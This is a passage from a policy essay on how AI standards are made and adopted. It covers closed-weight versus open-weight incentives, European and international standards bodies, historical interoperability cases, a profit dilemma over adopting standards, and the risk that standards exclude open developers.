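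The best evidence for a safety motive is that companies turn away paying customers. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April, and the filters on its public models block most security work. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company might refuse those sales to avoid losing far more money if somebody used its model in a disastrous attack. That motive is commercial, but it still makes the company more careful.

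Companies' statements to investors are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose such dangers, whatever they intend to do about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

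Supporters of open models have commercial motives too. Axios reported that the head of the chip maker Nvidia led the July open letter on open weights. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) warns that three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of models through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter. Anthropic concedes in a statement that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. That concession is a little more persuasive because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

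### Where the two motives would lead to different choices

The motives are easier to separate when the safe choice and the profitable choice differ.

| Situation | A company concerned only with safety | A company concerned only with profit |
|---|---|---|
| Its old model is weaker than models anyone can download | Has no reason to withhold the weights | Withholds them while the model or its design is still valuable |
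| A customer wants to take its records to a competitor | Supplies them in a usable format | Makes this difficult |
| A dangerous use would bring in a lot of money | Blocks it | Allows it unless the likely damages are larger |
| Auditors ask for evidence that a restriction is necessary | Provides it, with protection for secrets | Provides it only if this helps sales |

OpenAI and Anthropic do reasonably well in the third situation, because both refuse or vet many customers who want help with attacks. Safety is least convincing as an excuse in the second situation. When a hospital moves its conversation history to another supplier, nobody gains a new way to build a weapon. Some records could help people get around a filter, but a company could leave those out and export the rest.

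Standards for moving customer records are therefore a good place to start, since they mainly threaten profit. A rule that required companies to publish their best weights would also threaten safety, and a company could cite the safety risk to protect its profit.

### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC, international bodies that work together on AI, could write these standards, as could their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Other candidates are the IETF, which writes internet protocols, and industry foundations such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintain software and specifications that companies share.

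| Organisation | Who decides | Usual time | What makes the standard binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote each | About three years | A law or contract that refers to it |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies, with more weight for larger countries | About six years for European standards on average | EU recognition gives it legal effect, but companies can comply in other ways |
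| IETF | Individuals, whose chairs look for "rough consensus" without a formal vote | Often two years or more | Nothing legal, though products that ignore it may not connect |
| Industry foundation | Usually a board of paying members for money and strategy, and the project's maintainers for technical matters | Months for a new version | Nothing legal, though customers may expect it |

An ISO/IEC draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. IETF chairs must judge whether the group has dealt with serious objections, not simply count supporters, so a company cannot win by sending more staff, although it can afford to keep staff in a discussion for years.

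The European process can give a private standard legal effect. The European Commission first requests a standard, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, a committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 writes the draft. National bodies and other interested groups comment during the Enquiry stage, and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks the text and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

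CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission made its first request in 2023. Smith attributes the delays that followed to the complexity of the work, the committee's unusual size and diversity, and legal requirements that no international standard had covered. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI, but rejected it because it treated "risk" differently from the AI Act.

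CEN and CENELEC announced that they would skip the formal vote on certain late drafts if the Enquiry went well, and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first AI Act standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, more than five years after the committee began (Digital Policy Alert). The AI Act itself will not apply in full until 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

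EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports an October proposal from the Commission that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Four years is still slow for AI. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, they could catch up with eight successive generations of closed models in that time. A standard that defined the fields in a defender's credential could last much longer than one that named a particular benchmark and passing score, which would probably be out of date on publication.

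The request to JTC 21 concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. It does not cover a defender's credential or a test for deciding when to publish weights. Standards for these could gain legal effect through the European route, but somebody would have to make a new request first.

### Four earlier attempts

Faveri and colleagues examined four earlier efforts to make systems or rules work together, and they acknowledge that their cases are mostly European and North American. They declare no conflicts of interest, but Google.org paid for the report, and Google publishes its own protocols, so the funder has an interest in the conclusion that interoperability is worthwhile.

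| Case | What people standardised | What drove adoption | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | Ways to measure whether a material counts as "nano" | EU laws that depended on the answer, and EU research money | The legal definition came years before reliable methods |
| INSPIRE | Formats for environmental maps and data | An EU directive, legal action and more than €300 million | Data went out of date, and some countries ran two systems |
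| Telecommunications | Telegraph codes, equipment and cross-border fees | Railways, banks and traders that needed fast messages | The network depended on trust that disappeared in wartime |
| Internet and web | TCP/IP for the internet, then HTTP for the web | American government use and purchasing, and later public demand | Governments began blocking traffic and dividing the network |

In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Laboratories had no agreed way to check this, so they could classify the same material differently. NanoDefine, a project with 29 partners in 11 countries, compared more than 40 measuring techniques, wrote 23 detailed procedures, and built a software tool to help laboratories choose a technique. The Commission cited this work when it revised the definition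 in 2022. A government that restricted "dangerous" AI models before anyone agreed how to test them would make the same mistake the Commission made in 2011.

INSPIRE shows how companies might obey a law without achieving much. This 2007 directive told EU countries to publish environmental data in common formats, but only Belgium met the 2009 deadline for writing it into national law. By 2023 people could get more than 95% of the required datasets, yet 35% of those on rivers and other waters were out of date. Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic use. Spain spent €48 million converting its property records, then found that the new format worked badly with modern cloud services. Silos can appeal to public bodies as well as companies. Some French and Italian mapping agencies defended their own formats because they feared losing a competitive advantage.

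Faveri and colleagues blame INSPIRE's problems on rules that were too rigid and guidelines that were not binding. These criticisms are compatible because lawmakers fixed data formats, which needed to change as technology improved, but left countries considerable freedom over data quality. An AI standard could instead set firm rules about what a company has to prove and allow more freedom over the format.

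The telegraph agreement worked without compulsion. Before it, clerks often had to copy messages by hand at national borders because neighbouring countries used different equipment and codes. Delegates from twenty nations agreed common rules in Paris in 1865, and within a decade direct lines connected Europe's main commercial centres. But in August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 British intelligence intercepted a secret German telegram on British-controlled cables. A shared AI network would need to stay safe even after its members stopped trusting one another. Since Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, many engineers have favoured "zero trust" designs, which check every request, even those from inside the network.

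TCP/IP had a competitor called OSI, which ISO began developing in 1978 with support from France and other European countries. OSI's formal process gave participants many chances to delay a decision. The US Department of Defense started adopting TCP/IP in 1980 and moved its research network to it in 1983. Faveri and colleagues think government purchasing helped TCP/IP win regardless of its technical merits. This supports OpenMined's proposal that the US government repeat the approach. However, the government was then one of the few large customers for computer networks, and AI companies now have many others.

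### Why a company may refuse a standard that helps everyone

Suppose two AI companies of the same size are considering a standard that would let customers take their records to another provider. The table shows how each company's yearly profit would change from today, in millions of dollars, with Company A's figure first.

| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 30, 30 | −20, 50 |
| A refuses | 50, −20 | 0, 0 |

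If companies A and B both adopt the standard, each gains $30 million because more customers are willing to rely on AI. If only A adopts it, B can write software to import A's customers' records while making it hard for its own customers to leave. B earns more by refusing, whatever A does, and the same is true for A. So both refuse, and each misses out on the $30 million.

A reward worth more than $20 million a year to each company would change this. Suppose governments bought from any company that adopted the standard, and this business was worth an extra $25 million a year to each. Adopting would then earn a company $55 million instead of $50 million if the other company adopted, and $5 million instead of nothing if the other did not.

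These figures are invented, and some standards create no such dilemma. Anthropic gave away MCP because its models are more useful when they work with more tools. Similarly, Nvidia supports open models because people who run them need chips. Companies often share standards for things that make their main product more valuable, but are more protective of the product itself. AI providers might therefore accept another organisation's proof that a customer is a genuine defender, since this would bring in business, but be slower to let customers use their approvals with a competitor.

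A market leader may lose customers even if every company adopts the standard. In that case, a promise that competitors will join is not enough to persuade it. Companies may also stop supporting openness as they grow. The 2026 Brookings commentary argues that today's large platforms championed open access to the internet while they needed it, then closed their own systems once they were dominant.

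### Ways to change a company's decision

| Lever | Why a company might adopt the standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Large customers will buy only from companies that use it | It has little effect on companies that do not need those customers |
| Legal duty | Refusing brings fines or a ban | Companies may do the minimum |
| Liability relief | Following it makes legal penalties less likely | A weak standard can protect careless companies |
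| Insurance | Insurers charge less or refuse cover without it | Insurers have little data on rare disasters |
| Voluntary agreement | Members expect to benefit | The most dangerous company can stay out |

Procurement seems the best first step for portable records and defenders' credentials. Governments, banks and hospitals already buy AI services, and could require both in their contracts without waiting for a new law. They would need to agree on the same requirements, since a provider could ignore an unusual request from one hospital. Procurement would have little influence on a developer such as Z.ai, which can publish a model whether or not Western governments are customers.

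A legal duty applies even to companies that would rather lose a contract than open their systems. But Europe's messaging law, like INSPIRE, shows that a company can comply without giving many people a useful choice. Lawmakers would have to measure whether customers could switch suppliers, for example by timing how long it took a hospital to do so.

The EU's presumption of compliance gives companies something close to liability relief, although it does not protect them from every lawsuit. Companies value legal certainty. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations, including Mistral, describes recognised standards as the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. Full protection from lawsuits could be dangerous, because a company would have little reason to fix a problem that the standard had missed.

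Insurance has worked for other technologies. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the testing of electrical products at what became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Insurers can learn from thousands of fires, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. They could price ordinary losses from AI, such as a hosted agent deleting a customer's files. A developer of open-weight models would be harder to insure, since neither it nor the insurer knows who is using the model.

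Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points out that nobody enforces voluntary safety codes and that the least careful participant can undermine everyone else. It proposes that industry write the rules under government supervision. FINRA does this for American stockbrokers, and the electricity industry has a similar body to prevent blackouts.

Companies that cooperate on safety also need to know that they are not breaking competition law. In 2014 two US agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. AI companies could use a similar assurance before sharing a list of customers they had banned for misuse. The assurance should not cover sharing prices or business plans, or agreeing to shut out a competitor.

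### Standards that shut out open developers

Large companies could write a standard that excludes open developers without mentioning them, for example by requiring developers to monitor every user, cut off accounts or withdraw a model, which only a host can do. AI Frontiers argues that developers have little guidance on what counts as reasonable care beyond vague thresholds and customs that come mainly from closed companies.

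Such a requirement may still have a good safety reason. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, being unable to withdraw it is a real danger, even if that argument also benefits the model's competitors. Exclusion is more suspicious when a standard prescribes a method where requiring a result would be enough. For example, a rule that providers must record every request excludes all downloadable models. If the standard instead required that a model not give attackers significantly more help than they can already get, a developer of open weights could qualify by filtering its training data and testing the model after retraining.

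Patents can exclude open developers too. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC allow patent owners to charge reasonable fees for technology that a standard requires. A developer whose software anyone may copy has no practical way to count the copies and pay for each. The W3C generally requires its members to license such patents free of charge. That would be a better rule for a credential or a record format.

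It is hard to tell how much influence large companies have over Europe's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that these companies dominate the standards committee, JTC 21. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it said it had no official figures, and that the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check whether an "independent" expert has a large technology company as a client.

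Some evidence counts against the idea that large companies simply control the standards process. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the first AI Act standard. The consumer organisation ANEC also contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps fund this work, but its grants to the four main groups representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment total only about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind.

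The process is difficult to follow from outside. CEN and CENELEC do not publish their working documents, and AI Standards Hub describes how people without access to meetings had to piece together what was happening from fragments of minutes. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells a draft of the first standard from €149.80, which is trivial for Google but a nuisance for a volunteer who needs several standards. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Even so, outsiders can comment on a European draft, whereas most companies could not comment on the unpublished US review framework.

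The Commission's October proposal would require wider participation and provide free access to standards that support EU law. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source groups to benefit significantly. But wider participation may conflict with the aim of finishing standards two years sooner. JTC 21, a large and diverse committee, was late. Skipping the formal vote saved time, but it also removed one chance to stop a bad draft.

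The proposal would also make it easier for the EU to use specifications from outside its official bodies. Developers could then test and correct a credential or record format at the IETF or a foundation before European officials decided whether to give it legal effect. Open developers would probably have more influence at the IETF, where anyone can join a mailing list without paying a fee or representing a company. They would still need to find time to take part, while large companies can pay engineers to do so.
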